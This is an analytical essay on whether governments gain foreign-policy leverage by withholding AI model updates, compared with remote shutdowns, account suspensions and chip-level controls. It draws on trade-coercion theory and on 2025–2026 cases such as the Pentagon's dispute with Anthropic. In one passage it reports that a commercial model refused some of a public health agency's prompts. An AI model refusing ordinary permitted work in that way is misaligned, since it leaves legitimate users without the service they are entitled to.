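# Withholding AI model updates as a form of state power abroad

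## How AI systems abroad receive new versions, and how supply can be cut

A government with legal authority over a leading AI developer could withhold model updates as an instrument of foreign policy. It would decide whether and when other countries get the developer's new models, while leaving alone the models they already run. This power depends on the small number of countries that produce such models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems and account for all fifty of the top-ranked models. These two countries are the supplier states. Nearly every other country is to some degree a dependent state, meaning that its government or economy relies on models made under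 another state's authority.

Analysts disagree about how much this power matters, partly because users abroad get access to AI models in different ways. When a supplier stops sending new versions, a firm in Lyon that sends its questions to a server in Virginia is in a very different position from a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers.

### Models, weights and updates

An AI model is a program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an answer, a piece of code or a decision about what to do next. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers that the developer sets during training by repeatedly adjusting them against very large amounts of data. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough specialised chips can run the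 model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who runs it. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves or license them under strict terms. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

Weights do not wear out, so a model that sorts customs declarations well in March will sort the same declarations just as well in December if someone maintains the hardware. Without updates, however, it will lack anything the developer has made since March.

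An update is any change that a developer supplies to a system already in use, such as a new model generation, a revised version, a new safety filter or a security fix. A new generation normally brings new weights and new abilities. A safety filter is often separate software that screens requests and answers without changing the weights, and a security fix may change only the programs that serve the model to users. A government could therefore withhold a new generation but allow security fixes, or withhold both, and the two policies would do very different damage.

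### Four ways to use a foreign model

Most customers abroad use a model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers, and never hold the weights themselves. The developer installs each new version on its own machines, and the customer chooses among the versions on offer. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives every version its own identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an identifier never change, and a changed model gets a new identifier. This allows version pinning, in which a customer stays on a fixed version until it chooses to change. However, Anthropic can still alter the software around the weights, including safety filters, and warns that such changes occasionally shift a model's behaviour. It also retires old versions, with at least 60 days' notice according to its *Model deprecations*.

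A developer can cut off a model version within a day. Anthropic disabled its two newest models for all customers on the day it received a US order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Buying the same models through a large cloud company did not protect customers, because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the duty to comply fell on the models' supplier.

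Some customers use a model from a cloud region inside their own country. A region is a cluster of data centres from which a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google sells computing. Using a local region keeps the data in the country, but which versions of the model customers receive depends more on who operates the region.

In an ordinary cloud region, the foreign cloud company installs new versions of a model. Microsoft lets customers take a new version as soon as it becomes the default, wait until their current one expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades, but a deployment that has opted out stops working once its version retires. Microsoft gives the example of customers using an older model in its Japan East region. Its engineers would install the successor there to upgrade them, even if that model had not yet been offered in the region. Microsoft also schedules these upgrades region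 by region. Release schedules, which set the order and dates in which different users and countries get a new model, are therefore already routine, and a government that wanted some countries to wait would need to add little to them.

Amazon has gone further in Europe. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only EU residents working in the EU control the daily operations of its European Sovereign Cloud, which has no critical dependence on infrastructure elsewhere. TechRadar's *AWS brings ‘Sovereign’ cloud to Europe* reports that Amazon designed it to keep running indefinitely even if it loses contact with the rest of the world. That design covers only what the region already contains. New models still have to come from outside, and so far they have arrived late. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* describes Amazon's plans in 2026 to add one of its own smaller models and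 open-weight models from Mistral AI and OpenAI, a range that customers of its ordinary regions already had. Amazon also still owns the cloud, and nobody has yet seen how the European staff would respond to an American order to their parent company.

The French company S3NS is the clearest case of a local operator with power over updates. Thales, a French defence and technology group, owns most of it, and Google owns a minority stake. Google supplies the software and S3NS runs it. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how S3NS handles each Google update. S3NS first diverts the update to a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. Its staff open the files, run security checks and compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's before deciding whether to install it. They handle about five million updated components a year.

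S3NS can refuse a version but cannot install one that Google has not sent. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, reports that customers had been waiting about six months to get a service after Google delivered it, and that S3NS expected to cut the wait to about one month. He adds that Gemini, Google's closed model, would not be in the first catalogue of models, due in the second half of 2026, but would be added later, with no date given. The customers with the best local control over updates would start with only open models. Germany is trying a related arrangement with closed models, which OpenAI, Microsoft and the German software company SAP planned to launch for the public sector in 2026 on Delos Cloud, which uses Microsoft's technology.

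A customer can also keep closed weights on its own machines, which are sometimes air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection. This option is fairly new. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first top-tier closed model offered this way, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer it for their latest models. Microsoft (2026) has since begun to support large models on disconnected hardware that the customer owns, and still handles their updates.

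The supplier's control over air-gapped systems is mostly contractual. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* entitle a customer that runs the system itself to new versions promptly once they are generally available, and require it to install each software release within 30 days of notice. Google can end maintenance with a year's notice, or sooner for a given version if the law or a serious security risk requires it. It can suspend the use of its models immediately if the customer breaches the security rules. When the subscription ends, the customer must delete its copies, and for government customers this duty expressly covers the models. Both sides also agree to obey the laws that apply to them, so an export order would very likely override Google's obligation to supply new versions. It is unclear whether Google could enforce a suspension on a machine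 it cannot reach. A government willing to break the contract might keep a working copy, unless the software contains a check that makes it expire.

Microsoft also controls who can buy its disconnected product. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that buyers must first show a "validated business need", which Microsoft has not defined, and must stay within six months of the current version to keep support. A critic in Computer Weekly objected that general availability means little when the seller can withhold approval.

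Customers that download open weights choose which versions to install, and the developer cannot recall a model after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. The paper also warns that users can remove the safeguards. These customers must pay for their own hardware and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic infrastructure for government and other critical uses at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise states to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, because a government could restrict the channels that distribute them. They add that a developer or its government may withhold the next generation. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) cautions that weights alone may not give an organisation all the control it wants. A ministry can train a downloaded model further on its own documents, but the download does not include the data, chips and expertise needed to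 build a successor.

| Where the model runs | Who can install a new version | Who can refuse one | Who can stop the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, over the internet | Developer | Customer, until the old version retires; it cannot refuse changes to the surrounding software | Developer, at once |
| Domestic cloud region run by a foreign company | Cloud company | Customer, until the old version retires | Cloud company or developer |
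| Domestic cloud region run by a local operator | Local operator, after the supplier delivers | Local operator | Local operator |
| Closed weights on the customer's own disconnected machines | Customer, after the supplier delivers | Customer, at the risk of breaching its contract | Customer; the supplier can end the licence |
| Downloaded open weights | Customer, if the developer publishes them | Customer | Customer |

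Further down the table, customers gain the power to refuse a new version and keep the old one running, but they can never obtain a version that the developer will not release.

### Withholding, changing and disabling

People arguing about AI dependence often conflate three things a supplier can do to a foreign customer. The first, update denial, means refusing or delaying future versions while existing ones keep running. The second is sending a new version that behaves differently, for instance by declining military tasks that the old one performed. The third, remote disablement, which journalists often call a kill switch, means stopping a system already in use from a distance.

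Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make a similar division in their study of armed forces that depend on commercial models. They use "version drift" for the danger that a supplier's changes alter a model's recommendations or the tasks it will perform. "Withdrawal leverage" covers access that a supplier suspends, narrows, reprices or delays. The second category is too broad here, because suspension removes a model within hours, while delay does no harm on the first day. The harm from delay is relative and grows as other countries, including rivals, get models that the dependent state does not have. Delay is also easier to reverse, and easier to deny because a supplier can attribute it to safety testing or a chip shortage.

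Customers also need different defences against unwelcome changes in a model's behaviour than against being denied updates. Against unwelcome changes, a customer wants what Wei and Shu call version sovereignty, meaning control over substituting models, rolling back, pinning and the timing of upgrades. Apart from substitution, these controls don't help against denial, because they apply only to versions the customer can already get. Pinning can even have some of the same effect as denial, since a state that refuses new versions out of suspicion also ends up with an ageing model.

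On hosted services, the distinction between denying updates and disabling a system also becomes less clear over time. If a supplier withholds the successor and then retires the old version on its normal timetable, the customer is left with neither version, without any special shutdown.

### Control over a product and influence over a government

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by threatening or imposing a loss that state cannot easily avoid. The closest idea in the academic literature is what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the chokepoint effect, in which a state at the hub of a global network, such as the one banks use for payment messages, can cut others off from the network. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them.

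Suppose Washington can stop a new American model from reaching a certain country. That country's government will change course as a result only if it loses something it values, the alternatives are expensive or poor, and giving in looks better than holding out. The quality of the alternatives depends largely on the lag, the number of months by which the best alternative supplier trails the leading models. Withholding a model also has costs for the supplier state, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, although Woodward and Rogoyski think that a government can override that commercial interest.

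A state may gain leverage just by threatening to cut supply. Wei and Shu argue that the possibility of withdrawal shifts bargaining power once an institution has built its work around one family of models. There is some evidence that governments accept terms in return for access to American AI. The United Arab Emirates agreed to US export conditions and to limits on its cooperation with China. But that deal also involved chips and an enormous data-centre campus, so it is weak evidence of what the country would have conceded for new model versions alone.

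Model releases have a short history as an instrument of policy. Governments have withheld aircraft parts, chipmaking machines and software for much longer, and four questions make those cases comparable with AI:

1. How soon did denial hurt? A loss that takes years to bite gives the target time to prepare, and gives the government imposing it time to lose interest.
2. How long did the harm last? Some losses deepen as equipment ages, while others fade once a substitute is good enough.
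3. What workarounds appeared? These include rival suppliers, smuggling, stockpiles, home production and simply making do with the old version.
4. Did the target change its policy? This is the test of leverage, and the hardest to apply, because governments change course for many reasons at once. The record is also lopsided. A threat that works may never have to be carried out, so the cases in which a supplier actually cut somebody off will include more than their share of failures.

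## The case that withholding new versions gives lasting influence

The argument that a supplier state gains influence by withholding updates starts from a much older idea about trade. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that any government can stop its country's foreign trade, which gives it some power over every trading partner. That power depends on how much the partner would lose and how easily it could trade with another country instead. Hirschman drew on the example of Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s made its smaller eastern neighbours depend on it as a customer. The economist Barry Eichengreen describes Hirschman's "influence effect" as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Such a state may never need to make a threat, because partners who know what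 they could lose will often avoid offending it.

According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), economists David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. So if AI gives Washington unusual influence, the reason must be that other countries cannot find an equivalent product elsewhere, since American trade in general would not be enough.

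In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) extended the argument from pairs of trading countries to whole networks. Many networks grow around a few hubs because new users prefer to join where most others already are. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A rival system would need a large share of those institutions to move together. A state can therefore do a lot of damage by cutting others off from a hub, which is known as the chokepoint effect.

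Farrell and Newman set two conditions for cutting other states off from a hub. The state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and it needs domestic laws and agencies to use that authority. In their account, the United States met only the first condition for the internet. It could make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for making them cut other states off.

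AI models fit this theory only in part. A ministry can switch models without waiting for anyone else to do the same, and Farrell and Newman exclude goods that many suppliers sell and that need no network to deliver. AI is concentrated for a different reason, because leaders can build the next model more easily than followers can. Capable models help to make better ones, revenue buys more chips, and users generate more data, according to *Beware the Permanent Periphery* by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Leicht has made the fullest case that access to the newest models will divide countries. Competition among the leading developers offers foreign customers little protection, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fall under American law and switching between them leaves a customer within Washington's reach.

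### What is different about updates

AI developers release a leading model every few months, and each release lets the supplier state decide again whether to include a country, delay its access or leave it out. A country that made a concession in spring to get one model has to consider its supplier's goodwill again in autumn, when the next one is released. An embargo on grain or oil, by contrast, is one large decision, and the target starts adapting to it immediately.

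Denial can also be partial. In *Cut Off*, Leicht (2026) expects leading models to be released in stages. American security agencies would get a new model first and might delay its wider release while they used it to repair their own systems or attack an adversary's. Trusted American firms would come next, perhaps with a few foreign ones, followed by customers that had passed strict identity checks. Most other people would get the model months later through limited products such as chatbots, and would have unrestricted access only once its successor had entered the same process. A supplier state could then restrict access without banning a country outright, by moving it back a stage or by giving its banks a model while making its defence ministry wait.

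Withholding a new version would be easy to disguise. A supplier could explain the delay by citing safety, a chip shortage or distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a leading model's answers. Leicht expects developers to restrict access because of distillation anyway.

However, secrecy makes it harder for the supplier to win concessions, because a government that cannot tell whether it is being punished also cannot tell what would end the punishment. To gain a particular concession, the supplier would have to make its demand in private while publicly giving a technical reason for withholding the update, and then rely on the target to keep the secret.

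A government can withhold updates without hiding a device in the target's computers, because it needs authority only over the developer at home. It can therefore deny new versions even to customers with closed weights on disconnected machines, whose existing systems it may be unable to touch. Stopping a running system from a distance requires a way to reach it, which the owner may find and close. Withholding updates also leaves existing software running, such as a hospital's, so a government can use it to apply pressure in disputes too small to justify visible damage.

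Leicht thinks the growing loss from an ageing model is most serious where models compete directly, as in cyberattack and defence, financial trading or the sale of services at scale. He argues that no fixed level of ability is good enough in such contests. A bank's defences might work exactly as before and still fail because the attackers have a newer model.

Leicht also argues that withholding may cost the supplier less than it would with ordinary software. A software company that loses a foreign customer loses nearly the whole price, because one more copy costs almost nothing to make. An AI developer needs chips to answer every request, so when chips are scarce, it can sell customers at home the capacity it would have used abroad. If chips became plentiful, it could no longer make up for the lost foreign revenue this way.

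Finally, a country that wants to replace foreign AI models needs good models to build the replacements. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), Leicht said that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, already do much of the work inside leading laboratories, and that the best ones are American. A European laboratory without them would develop models more slowly while American laboratories continued to speed up. He guessed that a competitive project by allied countries would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and $500 billion over four years, with roughly $100 billion more for every six months of delay. If these rough estimates are even approximately right, few dependent states could replace American models on their own, and the United States could slow any attempt by withholding coding agents.

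### Whether a head start compounds

Leicht's larger claim is that early access to AI will permanently change which countries are rich and powerful. He counts 193 countries without a leading developer to tax or regulate. They will suffer from AI-enabled crime and cheaper foreign competitors whether or not they have good models themselves, but they may miss many of the benefits. In the future he describes, their economies keep growing and they buy older AI systems, but they gradually lose the ability to influence countries that have better ones. He calls this position the permanent periphery.

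He starts with Anthropic's spring 2026 release of its Mythos model, which at first went to no firm or government outside the United States. By late May, he writes, a small group of American firms had a two-month head start. He thinks similar delays could follow for later models and that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound.

A steady delay does not automatically compound. Suppose a country's entire output depended on how recent its models were, an assumption that favours Leicht's argument. He writes that American insiders talk as if growth of 5 per cent a year were the minimum. At that rate, a country always two months behind would produce about 0.8 per cent less than the leader. If output doubled every year, it would produce about 11 per cent less. In both cases the percentage gap would stay the same from year to year. A country that received no further updates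 would fall further behind with each release, but Leicht's two-month lag is much milder.

The gap will keep widening only if the head start makes the leader improve faster than the follower. Leicht explained to Reed how that might happen. A firm with the newest model designs a better product, tests it, feeds the results back into the model and designs the next product, all before its rival has begun. It might also patent discoveries that the rival would have made a few months later, which would legally bar the rival from using them for many years.

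Leicht also described conditions in which the delay would hardly matter. If a new material takes 24 months to reach the market, a firm that learns of it a few months late may lose very little. He thinks this is realistic for research and development in the near future, and expects short delays to become important only as factories and testing become more automated. His argument is therefore much stronger for cyber defence today than for manufacturing, where it is a forecast.

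The argument also depends on the best alternative suppliers staying behind. Leicht expects them to fall further behind because they have less money for chips and because Chinese companies seemed to him to be giving up releasing their models openly. They had not fully done so by December 2026, when the best open-weight models were still Chinese, some months behind the American leaders. He acknowledged to Reed that AI might still become a cheap commodity or that fast followers might keep up, and that a country without its own leading model is betting on an outcome like these.

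Leicht warns mainly about countries that cut themselves off. He thinks a middle power is most likely to end up on the periphery by protecting weaker domestic models and keeping American ones out. His reasoning also applies when a supplier state withholds the best models, because the damage comes from lacking them, whoever made that choice. He tells governments to secure access to American AI even if that means high payments, deep technological dependence and some political submission. If they follow this advice, Washington will gain influence without having refused anyone a model.

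### Trading access for concessions

Withholding new versions can give American officials leverage only if they want something in return. Sam Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, analysts and company staff in the United States, the Gulf and India for *The AI Export Dilemma*, and sorted their views on exporting AI into three strategies.

Supporters of a control strategy want to keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of close allies. They fear theft, misuse and a race among many AI powers, and many expect sudden breakthroughs that would make even a brief lead valuable. Supporters of a diffusion strategy want to sell American AI as widely and quickly as possible, before Chinese companies establish themselves. They tend to think AI will spread slowly through economies, as electricity did, so a country gains more by using it widely than by having it first.

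A strategy of leverage uses access to bargain with one country at a time. Some supporters would ask only for promises about AI, such as reporting accidents or protecting model weights from theft. Others would demand much more, and Winter-Levy's examples include dropping the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, ending military exercises with China, voting with the United States at the United Nations and giving American forces access to bases.

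Winter-Levy endorses none of the three but sees merit in each. He judged that the Biden administration was moving towards leverage and that the approach would suit Donald Trump's style of dealmaking. Leicht wrote in *Cut Off* that he was sure an American administration would eventually use its authority over new models to pursue wider interests, though he did not know when. He based this on the Trump administration's habit of linking unrelated matters, such as threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade.

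A government pursuing control would withhold models and ask for nothing, because it would only want to stay ahead. So even if many countries received a model late, researchers would still have to find a demand, or at least a condition for access, to show that anyone had tried to influence them.

Most of Winter-Levy's examples concern chips and data centres, where bargaining works somewhat differently. A buyer can use chips for years once they arrive, so the seller has to wait for the next order to regain its bargaining power. A model supplier can offer or withhold a new version several times a year. But a data centre is large and visible, and a government may give up more for one than for an upgrade whose value it cannot yet judge.

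Winter-Levy also describes how the bargaining can fail. If officials overestimate how scarce American technology is, they may lose the customer to China. If they underestimate it, they may give the technology away for too little in return. Slow negotiations also cause trouble. The Emirati company G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei technology, yet its partner Microsoft was still waiting for export licences, and according to Emirati sources Beijing used the delay to portray Washington as unreliable. The case offers some evidence for both sides, because G42 made a real concession before it received the goods, but the supplier then lost some of the goodwill it had gained.

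### Influence through the content of updates

A supplier can also influence its customers through what a new version will and will not do, the danger that Wei and Shu call version drift. Customers may struggle to prove that a supplier has changed a model's behaviour, because they often see only the supplier's documentation and cannot reconstruct why the system suppressed an answer. Wei and Shu add that officials may come to plan around what the dominant model allows and stop asking for anything else.

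Changes between model versions (version drift) and the supplier's power to withhold access (withdrawal leverage) can reinforce each other. An army that keeps using an old version to avoid new restrictions also goes without the improvements, and the more valuable those improvements are, the more unwelcome restrictions it may accept to get them. A supplier state could use such restrictions to discourage particular military operations without mentioning them in a negotiation.

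Wei and Shu write mainly about private companies, and their argument is conceptual. Their leading example is an early 2026 dispute in which the US Department of Defense treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The dispute shows that a supplier's rules can matter even to the world's most powerful military customer. But the department could punish its supplier under domestic law, which a foreign ministry usually cannot do. No government in this case ordered a developer to change a model to steer another state, so this part of the argument remains a possibility without a precedent.

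Some of the supporters of diffusion whom Winter-Levy describes want American models used abroad because they believe AI models carry the political and cultural values of the country that made them. This milder kind of influence would require no government order. It would come from supplying updates freely, so a government that withheld them would lose some of it.

### Why allies may concede more than rivals

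The countries that rely most on American AI include many US allies. Withholding updates may still give Washington useful leverage over them, even though governments prefer to threaten their enemies. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that economic threats win more concessions from allies than from enemies.

Drezner's explanation rests on how much future conflict each side expects. A government that gives in to a rival gives up whatever the rival demanded and also looks weaker in the next dispute, which it expects to come soon. It may therefore accept great hardship before it yields. An ally expects fewer serious disputes, so it compares its immediate losses from resisting with those from giving in. The same expectations make governments more willing to threaten rivals than allies. Drezner predicts that a government will threaten an ally only when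 the ally would lose a great deal and the government would lose little, and that these rare threats will often succeed.

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, begins with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but it still refused to leave Kuwait. The United States delayed and then refused $10 billion in loan guarantees that Israel wanted, and demanded that Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, would not agree and lost the election of June 1992. Yitzhak Rabin's new government accepted the American terms that August. Drezner also tested the theory statistically and reported strong support for it.

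The Israeli case resembles update denial more closely than most sanctions do, because Washington withheld a future benefit and stated its condition for granting it, without taking away anything Israel already had. But Israel knew exactly what the guarantees were worth, while a government refused a new model has to guess how much it is missing.

If Drezner is right, withholding updates would work best against countries such as Japan or Britain, and hardly at all against China, which makes its own models anyway. His theory also implies that Washington could not use it often. A supplier state that made new demands with every release would lead its allies to expect more disputes and to start resisting as rivals do. They would also have more reason to look for other suppliers. Frequent releases make the threat easy to renew, but renewing it often could weaken it, so a supplier might keep its influence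 longest by using the threat rarely.

### Findings that would refute the view

The view depends on the target country being unable to easily avoid the loss caused by missing new models. It would fail if countries without the newest American models turned to Chinese or open-weight ones and did about as well, including in contests such as cyber defence, where Leicht thinks the best model matters most. Good results on office work would be weaker evidence against the view, because an older model may be adequate for that work. The view would also fail if supplier governments could not control access in practice, for example because courts overruled them, developers evaded their orders, or customers routinely got the new models through resellers in other countries.

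The influence would be short-lived if countries that received a model months late caught up soon after it arrived and showed no lasting loss in trade, security or research. Leicht's claim about compounding would then be wrong. A supplier could still use delay to win a concession during a crisis, but it could not expect to shape another country's policy for years.

The hardest evidence to collect is how governments respond to pressure. The most useful cases would be those where a supplier state asked a friendly and heavily dependent government for something specific, offered or withheld only model access, and had little to lose itself. If friendly governments repeatedly refused under those conditions and accepted the older models, the claim to lasting influence would be wrong even if every technical part of the argument were right. A rival's refusal would prove little, since Drezner's theory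 predicts it.

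## The case that the power to switch systems off matters more

The opposing view is that a government gives way only when something it relies on stops working, and that a missing upgrade does too little harm, too slowly, to force it to. If a supplier cuts off a tax authority's software, holding out is very expensive from the first day. If the supplier only withholds the next version, the authority collects as much tax this month as last, and the government has time to look for another supplier or wait for the dispute to fade.

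The small loss from a steady two-month lag supports this view. At 5 per cent growth, the loss is less than 1 per cent of output, which a government might well accept to keep a foreign military base off its soil. The loss is also hard to notice. Few people miss a model they have never used, so its absence draws fewer complaints than an email failure across a ministry.

Officials who distrust foreign technology or its suppliers often worry about suddenly losing access to it. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the British MP Charlie Maynard asked how safe the country was with American companies so deeply involved in its defence and government systems. Hugh Milward of Microsoft replied that the company's British data centres were "not on wheels" and that Washington had an interest in continuing to export digital services. But Microsoft could stop serving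 a customer from a data centre without moving it. The F-35 fighter and the most advanced chipmaking machines raise similar suspicions.

Withholding a future benefit can also coerce a state, as when Israel accepted American terms in 1992 to obtain loan guarantees. It is therefore more defensible to say that the loss must be large and definite than that it must be immediate. A shutdown usually causes such a loss, but a missing model often does not. Carrying out a shutdown also removes much of the target's incentive to comply, because it has already suffered the loss and has good reason to replace the supplier.

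### Ending access to an account

The simplest way to disable a hosted service is to block the customer's account. The provider's servers check that an account has permission before answering a request, and the provider can withdraw that permission without touching anything in the customer's building.

On 28 July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company backed by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara's refinery ten days earlier as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine, and Microsoft, though American, was responding to those European rules. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that it could not reach its own data,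 although it had fully paid for its licences.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored Nayara's email, Teams and other services on the morning of 30 July, before the court heard the case. Rediff (2025) reported that the court then closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was still in discussions with European authorities.

The loss was immediate but lasted only about two days. Nayara cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Nobody had demanded a change in Indian policy in return for restoring the software, so the case cannot show whether a shutdown would have produced one. It does suggest that a target may find a quick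 remedy if the supplier does business within reach of its courts. A judge can order a company to restore a service that the customer has bought, but would have much less basis for ordering it to deliver a future model that no contract promised.

The facts are less clear for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other serious offences. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email, and Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

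Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process leading to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It said it had never suspended services to the court itself, and declined to say more because of customer confidentiality. Both versions can be true, since one official could lose an account while the court kept its services. Microsoft did not say whether its own staff or the court's had disconnected Khan. The United States later imposed sanctions on four of the court's judges, so cutting off the prosecutor's email had evidently not settled the dispute.

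Companies can also cut off a foreign government on their own initiative. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in *The Guardian* about a unit of the Israeli military. Microsoft could limit the action to the ministry unit because it knew which accounts belonged to it. But after the US order of June 2026 against foreign use, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

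### When the model runs in the customer's environment

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced unusually detailed evidence about what a supplier can do after it delivers a model. In March 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote a memorandum to justify treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He warned that the company could try to disable its model, or change the model's behaviour, during a military operation. If that were true, an American company could remotely disable a model used by its own country's armed forces, the most powerful in the world.

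Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after providing it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled in Anthropic's favour on most of its claims. Anthropic's role in deployment ends at that point, and it cannot see what users ask. It cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it must train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers.

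Anthropic therefore influences the delivered model mainly through earlier training, which shapes how the model responds and stays in the weights. The version for national security users also includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's ban on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare exists only in the contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it. By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025 and needed Anthropic's help when that model refused some of its prompts.

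The technical evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it had no kill switch. But the government offered nothing to rebut it and eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access. The finding also covers only Anthropic, not the cloud companies that host its models. A foreign ministry that rented a similar set-up from an American cloud company could still lose the service if the US government ordered that company to cut it off.

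The dispute also gives a rough idea of how disruptive it would be to lose a model suddenly. President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Although the Pentagon publicly called Anthropic a danger, it gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep serving it for up to six months in the meantime. Scientific American reports that Claude is hard to give up partly because staff have to remove each connection between a model and the other systems they use.

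Events in the same months also gave evidence that new versions matter. The Pentagon's existing Claude models could keep running during the transition, yet parts of the government quickly wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. By about mid-April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that agency heads were scrambling to work out how to use it to protect their systems. This fits Leicht's argument that the newest model matters most in cyber defence. However, Anthropic was offering Mythos to the government, so the episode shows demand for a new version but not what a government would concede to get one.

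### Controls built into chips

A supplier state that cannot reach a model on a foreign machine might try to control the chips it runs on. A chip could in principle report its location, block certain kinds of computation, or stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. The Center for a New American Security has studied such "governable" chips. Because the control would be built into the hardware, it could affect any model running on the chip, including an open-weight model from another country.

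Location checks are closest to becoming law. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) reports that supporters have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, and argues that without such checks the United States has no idea where its most important chips go.

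The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks or something similar. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the original bill as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches. An August 2025 amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required every covered chip to permit location verification before export. A House committee considered a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's definition of a security mechanism, which includes hardware, software and periodic audits at the buyer's site. An exporter might therefore comply by letting inspectors count the chips, if the Commerce Department chose that method.

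The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July lawmakers moved to attach it and two related measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but the measure was still not law on 5 December 2026. It is mainly meant to find smuggled chips, and locating a chip does not enable Washington to shut it down.

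In the summer of 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point of failure to exploit. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attacker who captured the switch could do damage far beyond AI. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined public confidence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks and argues that they could also expose allied countries that depend on American chips.

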